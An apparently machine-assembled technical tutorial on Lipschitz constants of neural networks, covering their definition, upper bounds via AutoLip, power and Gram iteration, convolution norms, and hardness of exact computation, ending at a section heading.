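# Lipschitz Constraints on Neural Networks: Estimating, Enforcing and Using Them for Robustness and Fairness

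## What a Lipschitz constant says about a network

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for example, turns a picture's pixel values into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, two inputs 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.3 apart.

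The Lipschitz constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces his first use of such a condition to an 1864 study of Fourier series. About a decade later, he used it to establish when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine learning researchers took it up largely because of adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to make a model err. A small Lipschitz constant limits how much any small input change, adversarial or not, can alter a network's output.

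### The definition and its norms

Let f be a function from n numbers to m numbers. It is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The Lipschitz constant L(f) is the smallest such L, which is the same as

L(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs with x ≠ y,

where "sup" (supremum) means the lowest number that none of the ratios exceeds. Usage varies a little. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, give the name to any L that satisfies the inequality, while Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, reserve it for the smallest. The second usage is the clearer one, since it leaves the term "Lipschitz bound" free for any number that someone has proved to be at least as large as the constant. For a classifier the condition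 concerns the scores. The predicted label jumps from one class to another at a decision boundary, and no function that jumps is Lipschitz.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the length of a vector. The three common norms are ℓ2, which is Euclidean length, ℓ1, which adds up the absolute values of the entries, and ℓ∞, which takes the largest absolute value. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) allows any norm on the input side and any other on the output side. The choice can change the Lipschitz constant a great deal, so a constant quoted without its norms is incomplete. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixels of a small image has a constant of 784 under ℓ∞, because a change of ℓ∞ size 0.01 can move every pixel by 0.01 and the sum by 7.84. Its constant is √784 = 28 under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ1.

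### Singular values and the Jacobian

Most networks alternate linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. An activation function then acts on each entry of the result separately. The most common one is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is exactly the largest value of ‖Wa‖ / ‖a‖ over all non-zero vectors a, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Gouk and colleagues list the result for each norm, using the same norm for inputs and outputs. Under ℓ1 it is the largest sum of absolute values in a column of W, and under ℓ∞ the largest such sum in a row. Under ℓ2 it is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of W. A matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid,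 possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes.

The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends the vector (1, 1), of length √2, to (3, 9), of length √90, stretching it by a factor of √45, or about 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), stretching it by a factor of √5, or about 2.24. These factors are the matrix's two singular values, and the larger is its Euclidean Lipschitz constant. Its constant is 7 under ℓ1, the larger of the column sums 7 and 5, and 9 under ℓ∞, the larger of the row sums 3 and 9.

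A whole network bends, so no single matrix describes it everywhere. Near any one point, though, a matrix does describe it to a close approximation. This is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the domain:

L(f) = sup ‖J(x)‖, over all inputs x,

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x and, in the Euclidean case, the norm is the spectral norm. Scaman and Virmaux take this from Rademacher's theorem, which guarantees that a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian at almost every point. The exceptions, such as the kinks of a ReLU network, fill no volume.

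The equality holds because each side bounds the other. For two inputs very close together, the ratio in the definition is nearly the stretch that the Jacobian applies in that direction, so no Jacobian norm can exceed L(f). Conversely, the output change between x and y is the sum of the changes over small steps along the straight line joining them. Each step contributes at most the largest Jacobian norm times the length of the step, so the total is at most that norm times ‖x − y‖. If the line runs along a kink, an arbitrarily small shift moves it off. The line must also stay inside the domain, which it does when the domain is convex. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states the result with this condition.

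### Two small networks

Networks A and B, each with one input, two ReLU units and one output, are small enough to work through by hand. Both have first-layer weights (1, −1) and no biases, so for an input x the units produce relu(x) and relu(−x). Network A adds these values, using output weights (1, 1), and network B subtracts the second from the first, using output weights (1, −1).

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output of A | Slope of A | Output of B | Slope of B |
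|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | x | 0 | x | 1 | x | 1 |
| x < 0 | 0 | −x | −x | −1 | x | 1 |

Network A computes |x| and network B computes x. Each has one input and one output, so the norm of its Jacobian is the absolute value of its slope. That value is 1 on both sides of zero for both networks, so both have Lipschitz constant 1. The definition gives the same answer. For network A, the difference between |x| and |y| is never more than |x − y|, and equals it when x and y have the same sign. For network B, the distance between the outputs always equals |x − y|.

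The table leaves out x = 0, where both units are at their kink and standard differentiation software can return the wrong slope. Such software applies the chain rule with a fixed value s for the slope of the ReLU at zero, which gives 2s for network B. PyTorch, a widely used library, sets s = 0 and would return a slope of 0 for a function whose slope is 1 everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis give a similar example in which the computed slope is too large. The expression 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) also equals x, but PyTorch computes its slope at zero as 2, so taking the largest Jacobian norm from that output would give the wrong constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weights with zero volume among all possible settings. Network B is in that set because both of its units switch at the same input.

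### Composition

When one function feeds into another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz bound for the combined function. If f₁ has constant L₁ and f₂ has constant L₂, an input change of size r becomes at most L₁r after f₁ and at most L₂L₁r after f₂. Repeating this step through every layer gives the product bound for a whole network, which is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants.

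The product can be larger than the true constant. Suppose f₁ doubles the first coordinate of a point and halves the second, and f₂ halves the first and doubles the second. Each has Euclidean constant 2, so the product is 4. But applying f₁ and then f₂ returns every point to where it started, so the true constant of the composition is 1. Multiplying the constants treats the direction f₁ stretches most as if it were also the direction f₂ stretches most, but here the two directions are at right angles.

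### Layer norms and adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, connected this arithmetic with the behaviour of image classifiers. Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a standard numerical optimiser. On every sample they tried, in networks for handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and YouTube frames, they found a hard-to-see perturbation that changed the prediction.

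Random noise of the same size had much less effect. On digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

To account for this, Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a chain of layers and bounded the Lipschitz constant of each. Scaman and Virmaux credit them with the first such bound for a neural network. In AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, the layer bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, so every layer could in principle enlarge a perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues claimed only that the bounds are consistent with adversarial perturbations, since a large upper bound may be loose and does not prove that any exist.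 Brau and colleagues go further and take the size of the bounds as an explanation of why nearly identical images can receive very different scores.

Szegedy and colleagues added that small bounds rule such perturbations out. This is true only if the bounds are small relative to the gaps between the classifier's scores. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides the Lipschitz constant by 1,000 but changes none of the predictions, so the same perturbations still fool the classifier.

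### Global and local constants

The constant defined above is global because it covers all pairs of inputs. Restricting x and y to a region, such as a ball around one image, gives a local Lipschitz constant, which can never exceed the global constant and may be far smaller. Some functions have only local constants. The slope of x² grows without limit, so x² has no global constant, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. According to Luo and colleagues, the standard attention layer of a transformer also has local constants but no global one.

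A slight change to network B makes its global and local Lipschitz constants differ. If its second unit has a bias of 0.0001, the network computes relu(x) − relu(0.0001 − x). For inputs between 0 and 0.0001, both units are on and their slopes add up to 2. Everywhere else the slope is still 1. The global constant therefore doubles to 2, while the local constant on the interval from 1 to 2 remains 1. For an input of 1.5 and changes of up to 0.5, the local constant gives a guarantee twice as strong as the global one. However, a local constant covers only its own region and has to be computed again for the next input.

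### Upper bounds and sampled estimates

An upper bound L̂ on a network's Lipschitz constant L(f) guarantees that an input change of size r moves the output by at most L̂r. This holds even if L̂ is loose, though a looser bound gives a weaker guarantee.

A lower bound on the constant is often easier to find, by computing the Jacobian norm at many sample points and keeping the largest. No sampled value can exceed the true supremum, so the constant is at least this large, but it may be much larger. If 1,000 inputs to the altered network B are drawn at random between −5 and 5, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them lands in the steep strip. In the other 99% of runs, the estimate would be 1, and a guarantee based on it would be false.

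Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to close this gap with statistics in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. To compute their score, CLEVER, they sample gradient norms in a ball around an input and use extreme value theory, the study of how the maxima of random samples behave, to estimate the maximum over the whole ball. Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, with very narrow ramps between the steps to keep the function Lipschitz. The combined network is about as easy to fool as before, but almost every sampled point lies on a flat step, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. Narrowing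 the ramps makes the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small.

On ordinary networks, sampling may come much closer to the true Lipschitz constant than the product bound does. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a ReLU classifier on points in a two-dimensional square, where they could check the answer by brute force. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8. Sampling a million points across the whole square raised it only to 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1. They attribute this to the function changing fastest near the decision boundary, which the training points lie close to.

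For ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the sampled estimate and the product bound differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Its inputs have 150,528 dimensions, too many for a brute-force check. Khromov and Singh instead tested ResNet18, a smaller network of the same type. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms and measured the norms at a million mixtures of those images. The norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.

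The sampled figure is good evidence of how sensitive these networks are on and around natural images. It is weaker evidence about the worst case, because random sampling tends to miss adversarial perturbations. It is a reasonable choice for describing a network or tracking its sensitivity during training, but a certificate requires an upper bound.

### Three practical jobs

Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network requires a number that is provably at least as large as the true constant, close to it, and feasible to compute for a network of realistic size. Methods differ mainly in which of these properties they sacrifice.

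Training a network to have a small bound means repeating the calculation at every training step, often many thousands of times. The calculation must therefore be fast, and the training algorithm must be able to reduce the bound, unless the layers are built so that their constants are fixed from the start. Shrinking the constant helps only if the scores of different classes also stay well apart.

Using the bound requires additional information to interpret a change in output. For robustness, this is the margin, the winning class's lead over the next class. The margin and the bound together give a certified radius within which the prediction cannot change. For individual fairness, the additional information is a measure of how similar two people are, so that the bound limits how differently a model may treat them.

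The jobs depend on one another. Brau and colleagues point out that a bound measured after ordinary training is of little practical use for certification. The product bound is usually far too pessimistic, and even a better estimate helps little because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the data.

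## A quick upper bound from the layers

The product bound covers networks whose layers form a single chain. Many networks branch, with one layer's output feeding several later ones, and Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip algorithm covers those too. It works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that a deep learning library already keeps to compute gradients. One pass through the graph gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole function.

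### AutoLip step by step

First, put the operations in an order such that each one uses only the input and earlier results. Call the input θ₀ and the results θ₁ to θ_K, where θ_K is the network's output. AutoLip gives each result θ_k a number L_k, which bounds its Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. It starts with L₀ = 1 and then computes, for each operation in turn,

L_k = Σ B_{k,i} · L_i, over the earlier results θ_i that feed into operation k,

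where B_{k,i} is the largest norm that the partial derivative of operation k with respect to θ_i can reach. The last number, L_K, is the bound. Along a single path the rule multiplies, and where branches meet it adds.

The rule follows from the chain rule, which gives the Jacobian of θ_k as a sum of products, one for each incoming branch. The norm of this sum is at most the total obtained by multiplying the norms within each product and adding the results. AutoLip also maximises each partial derivative separately, even if no single input makes them all large at once.

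AutoLip uses the actual value of anything that does not depend on the input. This matters for multiplication, because a product of two quantities has no Lipschitz constant if both can grow without limit. In Wx, the weight matrix W is fixed, so the derivative with respect to x is W and AutoLip returns the exact constant, ‖W‖. Dot-product attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so AutoLip gives no finite bound for it.

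Scaman and Virmaux illustrate the algorithm with the function ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − w sin x|, where w is a fixed positive number. One possible order of operations is this:

| Result | Operation | Largest partial derivatives (absolute value) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| θ₂ | sin x | 1 | 1 |
| θ₃ | w · θ₂ | w | w |
| θ₄ | θ₁ − θ₃ | 1 and 1 | 1/2 + w |
| θ₅ | absolute value of θ₄ | 1 | 1/2 + w |
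| θ₆ | ln(1 + e^θ₁) | 1 | 1/2 |
| θ₇ | θ₅ + θ₆ | 1 and 1 | 1 + w |

The bound is 1 + w, which here equals the true constant. At odd multiples of π the cosine is −1, so x/2 − w sin x has slope 1/2 + w. Far to the right, this expression is positive and the slope of the logarithm term approaches 1/2, so the slopes of the two branches add up to nearly 1 + w at these points. With w = 1, the total slope is 1.91 at x = π and 1.9998 at x = 5π.

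### Plain networks and residual blocks

A plain network has only one path, so AutoLip multiplies the Lipschitz constants of its layers. The constant is the spectral norm for a linear layer and 1 for a ReLU, so the result is the product bound ‖M₁‖ · ‖M₂‖ · … · ‖M_K‖, where M₁ to M_K are the weight matrices.

In networks A and B from the previous section, the first layer has weights (1, −1) and spectral norm √2. The output weights, (1, 1) in A and (1, −1) in B, also have norm √2. The bound is therefore 2 for both networks, twice the true constant of 1.

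The calculation ignores biases, so the bound has to hold for every choice of them. This accounts for the whole gap between the bound and the true constant for network B. Changing one of its biases to 0.0001 raised its true constant to 2, which equals the bound. In network A, by contrast, the two units have opposite slopes and cancel whenever both are on, so no choice of biases raises its constant above 1.

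A residual block adds its input to the output of some layers g, giving x + g(x). Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + Lip(g), where the 1 comes from the direct branch and Lip(g) is the Lipschitz constant of g. This bound can be loose because the branches may cancel. For example, if g(x) = −x, the block always outputs zero, but the bound is 2.

For a stack of residual blocks, the bounds multiply. If the earlier layers triple every distance and g doubles it, the block's output can move 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 times as far as the input. An appendix to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule as a sum, but the result here, 3 + 2 = 5, is not a valid bound.

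Luo and colleagues prove a bound for branching networks that multiplies the layer constants along each path from input to output and adds up the paths. AutoLip, from the 2018 paper, already computes the same sum without listing the paths, which matters because a stack of 50 residual blocks has 2⁵⁰ of them. Luo and colleagues present their bound as new and describe the 2018 paper as restricted to sequential networks, but that restriction applies only to SeqLip, the paper's second algorithm.

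### Power iteration without the matrix

AutoLip needs the spectral norm of every linear layer. For a layer with weight matrix M, power iteration approximates this norm by starting with a random vector v and repeatedly replacing v with MᵀMv, rescaled to length 1, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. Each step stretches v most in the direction that M stretches most, so v turns towards that direction. The length of Mv for the final v is the estimate of the norm.

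Scaman and Virmaux found a way to do this without writing out M. For a layer f(x) = Mx + b, let g(x) = ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖². Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) = ½‖Mx‖², whose gradient is MᵀMx. A deep learning library can compute this gradient automatically. Each step takes about one forward and one backward pass through the layer, and the method works for any linear layer the library can run.

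The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because v has length 1 and the spectral norm is the most that M can stretch any vector of length 1. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has spectral norm √45 ≈ 6.7082. Starting from v = (1, 0), the successive estimates are 5, 6.6717 and 6.7077.

The speed depends on the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. In this example the ratio is 1/3, so each step cuts the error about eighty-fold. Large random matrices have ratios much closer to 1. Delattre and colleagues tested 100 of them, each 2,000 by 1,000, and found that the estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 steps and 0.14% too low after 100.

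Errors of this size compound when the layer norms are multiplied. If the estimated norm of each of 50 layers is 3.3% too low, the product is only 19% of its correct value. The product may still exceed the network's true constant, but it is no longer a proven bound.

### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues' alternative, Gram iteration, approaches the spectral norm from above. It begins with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be smaller than the largest of them. Replacing M with MᵀM squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum. After t such replacements, the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm bounds the spectral norm of the original matrix. For the same small matrix, the two methods close in from opposite sides:

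| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |

On the large random matrices, ten steps of Gram iteration took 1.8 milliseconds and gave a value less than 0.001% too high. Power iteration needed 1,000 steps and 104 milliseconds for similar accuracy, and an exact decomposition took 1.5 seconds. But Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, so it needs the matrix written out. The entries also grow so fast that the program must rescale them at each step and undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer a bound.

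### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Images and feature maps usually have several channels, and the kernel has a separate k × k grid for each pair of input and output channels. The operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix. For 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56 × 56 image, a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights, but the matrix has about 40 billion entries.

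One shortcut is to rearrange the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and compute that matrix's spectral norm. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, call this a useful heuristic for training but note that the result often differs considerably from the norm of the convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 blur replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. If the image wraps around, the blur leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged and has norm 1, but the rearranged kernel is a row of nine entries of 1/9, with norm 1/3.

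The error is always an underestimate, so the rearranged kernel's norm alone may not be a valid upper bound. The rearranged kernel is one block of the full matrix, the rows that produce a single output pixel, and a block cannot have a larger norm than the whole matrix. Multiplying the kernel's norm by k gives a valid upper bound. Each pixel appears in at most k² of the patches the kernel is applied to, so cutting an image into patches increases its Euclidean length by a factor of at most k.

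Sedghi and colleagues compute the norm exactly for circular padding, in which the kernel wraps around from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. Such a convolution can change a wave's strength and position but not its frequency. With several channels, a small matrix describes how the channels mix at each frequency. An n × n image has n² frequencies, and the spectral norm of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among these n² matrices. The method takes two lines of NumPy, which apply a Fourier transform to the kernel and then compute a singular value decomposition at each frequency.

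With m input and m output channels, the number of operations grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing the full matrix. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, that is roughly a million times fewer operations. The method assumes that the kernel moves one pixel at a time (a stride of 1). For larger strides, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no practical algorithm for listing the singular values and uses power iteration instead.

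Gram iteration can replace the decompositions, since the matrices at each frequency are small enough to write out. Delattre and colleagues timed the methods on all the convolutions of ResNet18:

| Method | Result | Cost | Time for ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration on the layer | Approaches the true norm from below, for any padding and stride | One forward and one backward pass per step | 0.71 s (100 steps) |
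| Rearranged kernel | Too low by a factor of up to k | One small spectral norm, whatever the image size | not timed |
| Fourier method (Sedghi and colleagues) | Exact for circular padding and stride 1 | n² small decompositions | 185 s |
| Gram iteration (Delattre and colleagues) | Upper bound for circular padding and stride 1 | n² small matrix products per step | 0.039 s |

Most image classifiers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the guarantee does not automatically carry over to them. Delattre and colleagues say that their values for ResNet18 are always above the zero-padding reference, which they computed by power iteration, but their table has an exception. For one layer, Gram iteration gives 4.39 and the reference is 4.41. Power iteration errs on the low side, so the true norm of that layer must be at least about 4.41, and 4.39 is slightly too low to be a valid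 bound.

At stride 1, running the Fourier method or Gram iteration for an image k − 1 pixels wider and taller restores the guarantee for zero-padded layers. A zero-padded convolution gives the same result as adding zeros around the image, applying a circular convolution to the larger image and cropping the output. Adding zeros leaves the norm unchanged and cropping never increases it, so the bound for the circular convolution also holds for the zero-padded layer.

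### Activations, pooling and normalisation

The remaining layers have constants that a formula gives directly. The table lists them for the Euclidean norm.

| Layer | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, ELU (with parameter α) | the larger of 1 and α |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| Softmax | 1/2 |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Max-pooling | √m, where m is the largest number of windows that share an input |
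| Average pooling, separate k × k windows | 1/k |
| Batch normalisation, after training | largest absolute value of γ/√(σ² + ε) |
| Layer normalisation | at most the largest absolute value of γ, divided by √ε |

The values for activations come from Luo and colleagues, who corrected the value of 1 given by Scaman and Virmaux for the sigmoid and by Gouk and colleagues for the softmax. The old values still give valid bounds, but loose ones. In a network with four sigmoid layers, using 1 makes the bound 256 times larger than necessary. Treating GELU as 1-Lipschitz is a more serious mistake because its constant is above 1. Twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3, and omitting it would invalidate the bound.

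Scaman and Virmaux also give max-pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window of its input, a constant of 1, but this is correct only if the windows do not overlap. If they do, one pixel can be the largest in several windows. For example, take the values 0, 1, 0 and two windows, one covering the first two values and the other the last two. Both outputs are 1, and raising the middle value by 0.1 raises both by 0.1. The output therefore moves by 0.1 × √2, so the constant is at least √2.

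*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) proves that the exact value is √m and notes that the literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) had already given the bound for other norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the value is 1 even with overlap, but Scaman and Virmaux define their constant in the Euclidean norm.

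The error affects AlexNet, one of the networks they tested. Its three max-pooling layers use 3 × 3 windows placed two pixels apart, so a pixel can belong to four windows and each layer has constant 2. If they used 1 for these layers, as their list implies, their AutoLip value of 3.62 × 10⁷ must be multiplied by eight to be a proven bound. Delattre and colleagues use m instead of √m, which gives 4 per layer instead of 2, so their bound is valid but looser than necessary.

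Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each channel and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the channel's variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. After training, μ and σ² are fixed, so the layer is linear apart from a shift. A channel with a small variance can make the layer's Lipschitz constant large, so *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) merges batch normalisation with a neighbouring linear layer before computing the norm. Suppose a linear layer multiplies two channels by 0.1 and 1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 10 and 1. The separate norms are 1 and 10, with product 10, but the merged layer multiplies both channels by 1, so its norm is 1.

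During training, σ² depends on the current batch, so the fixed formula no longer strictly applies. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) used it anyway and found that it still controlled the Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues use a moving average of the variance.

Layer normalisation uses a similar formula, but computes the mean and variance from the entries of each input vector, so the divisor changes with the input. The layer is steepest where all the entries are equal, because the variance is then zero and only ε remains under the square root. With every γ equal to 1 and PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001, its Lipschitz constant is about 316. For vectors whose entries have a standard deviation of at least 1, the norm of the Jacobian is at most 1. The product bound uses the worst case at every layer, so two layer normalisations multiply it by 100,000.

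## Why the exact constant is hard to compute, and what SeqLip gains

The product bound is quick to compute because it handles one layer at a time. The exact constant depends on how the layers combine, which in a ReLU network changes from input to input as units switch on and off. The activation pattern records which units are on for a given input. While the pattern stays the same, the network is linear apart from a shift, so its Jacobian does not change. A ReLU network therefore has finitely many Jacobians, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of their norms. But 100 hidden units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, which is far too many to check.

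### The NP-hardness proof

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with two layers. An algorithm that computed it quickly for every network could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists believe such an algorithm exists.

Take a two-layer network f(x) = M₂ relu(M₁x). Write its activation pattern as a vector σ, with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The Jacobian is then

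J = M₂ diag(σ) M₁,

where diag(σ) is the matrix with σ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it deletes the signals of the units that are off.

The proof uses a network with one output that simply adds up the hidden units, so M₂ is a row of ones. Its Jacobian is the sum of the rows of M₁ that belong to units that are on. If wᵢ is the i-th row, the squared length of this sum is

‖Σ σᵢwᵢ‖² = σᵀHσ, where H = M₁M₁ᵀ.

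This is a quadratic function of σ, and it is convex because it is a squared length. The lowest point of a convex function is easy to find by moving downhill. Finding the highest point by moving uphill is less reliable, because the search can stop at a point that is higher than everything nearby but lower than some distant point.

The possible patterns are the corners of a hypercube, the set of vectors whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. A convex function reaches its maximum over a hypercube at a corner, so allowing fractional entries does not change the maximum. Maximising a convex quadratic over a hypercube was already known to be NP-hard. Scaman and Virmaux turn any such problem whose matrix H has full rank into a network whose squared Lipschitz constant equals the maximum. A fast algorithm for Lipschitz constants would therefore solve the quadratic problem quickly too.

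### Why the best pattern must be reachable

This reduction works only if some input produces the best pattern. Each input determines the state of every unit, so some corners of the hypercube may correspond to no input. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. The pattern with only the first unit on would give a slope of 1, but no input produces it because the two units always switch together.

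Scaman and Virmaux rule this out by requiring H to have full rank. M₁ can then produce any vector of hidden values, so every pattern of positive and negative entries is reachable. This requires at least as many inputs as hidden units.

For their network, the requirement is stronger than necessary. Let g be the sum of the rows for the pattern that makes this sum longest. Every unit that is on must have wᵢ · g > 0, because otherwise removing its row would make the sum longer. Every unit that is off must have wᵢ · g < 0, because otherwise adding its row would make the sum longer. The input g therefore switches on exactly the units in this pattern. This argument relies on all the output weights being positive, and the example relu(x) − relu(x) shows how it can fail when their signs differ.

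### Networks with few inputs

The 2018 proof uses many inputs, so it doesn't show whether the constant is easier to compute for networks with few inputs. In a two-layer network with d inputs and n hidden units, each hidden unit switches on or off at a hyperplane. The hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, one for each reachable on/off pattern, and the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ. With 100 hidden units, 2 inputs give at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can check almost instantly, but 10 inputs can give about 19 trillion.

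*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking every region is close to the best possible method if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. If so, the exponent in the running time of any exact algorithm must grow in proportion to d, for each of the usual norms.

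The proof turns the search for a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another, into the problem of computing a Lipschitz constant. The clique must contain one point of each of k colours, and the network has k + 1 inputs. Each of the first k inputs selects a point of one colour. The hidden units form T groups, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours, and the groups can all be active together only if the selected points form a clique. The last input feeds every group, so the slopes of the active groups add up. If the graph contains such a clique, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T², and otherwise it is at most 8T² − 8. For three colours, T is 6 and the two bounds are 288 and 280. Computing the constant exactly therefore determines whether such a clique exists.

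Networks whose output weights are all positive, like the one in the 2018 proof, compute convex functions, which makes some problems easier. Froese and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of these networks under the ℓ1 norm takes polynomial time to compute. The Euclidean constant remains hard to compute. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exponent in the running time must still grow with d. The paper lists three independent proofs of hardness from about the same time, including one from an agentic AI pipeline.

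### Approximate answers

The gap between 288 and 280 is less than 3%, so the clique proof does not rule out a good approximation. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) gives one for two-layer networks. It approximates what the paper calls the formal Lipschitz constant, the largest Jacobian norm over all activation patterns, reachable or not. In the Euclidean case, a polynomial-time algorithm computes an upper bound that is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times this constant. Guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard.

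For networks with positive output weights, the formal constant equals the true one. The networks in the 2018 proof are of this kind, so their constants are hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate to within about 25%. With output weights of both signs, the formal constant may itself be far too high. For example, it is 1 for relu(x) − relu(x), whose true constant is 0.

A third layer removes even this guarantee. Jordan and Dimakis showed this for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms using the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined. Their network has one input and one late hidden unit per point. The hidden unit switches on only if its point's input is close to 1 and the neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so two joined points never have their units on together. Each unit that is on adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the relevant norm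 when ℓ∞ measures the input change. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the size of the largest independent set. For three points joined in a row, it is 2, because the two end points are not joined to each other.

Independent set is among the hardest problems to approximate. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer even within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. The same limit applies to approximating the network's Lipschitz constant.

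Froese and colleagues describe a simpler argument that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard. It is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a two-layer network is ever positive. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a three-layer network that is zero everywhere if the output is never positive, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is above 0. An approximation within any factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether the output is ever positive.

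### What the proofs do not say about a particular network

These results concern algorithms that must work on every network. The hard networks have weights chosen to encode a graph problem, and none of the proofs shows that ordinary training produces such weights. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants for networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The 60 units allow about 10¹⁸ patterns, but their solver took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, so the difficulty varied widely even between similar problems.

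An upper bound can also sometimes be confirmed as exact. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, give a test that can do this for the local constant around a chosen input. The calculation becomes intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near that input.

Upper bounds such as the product bound can still be computed quickly. The three-layer results rule out only a fast method that guarantees a tight bound every time.

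### Why the product bound is too high

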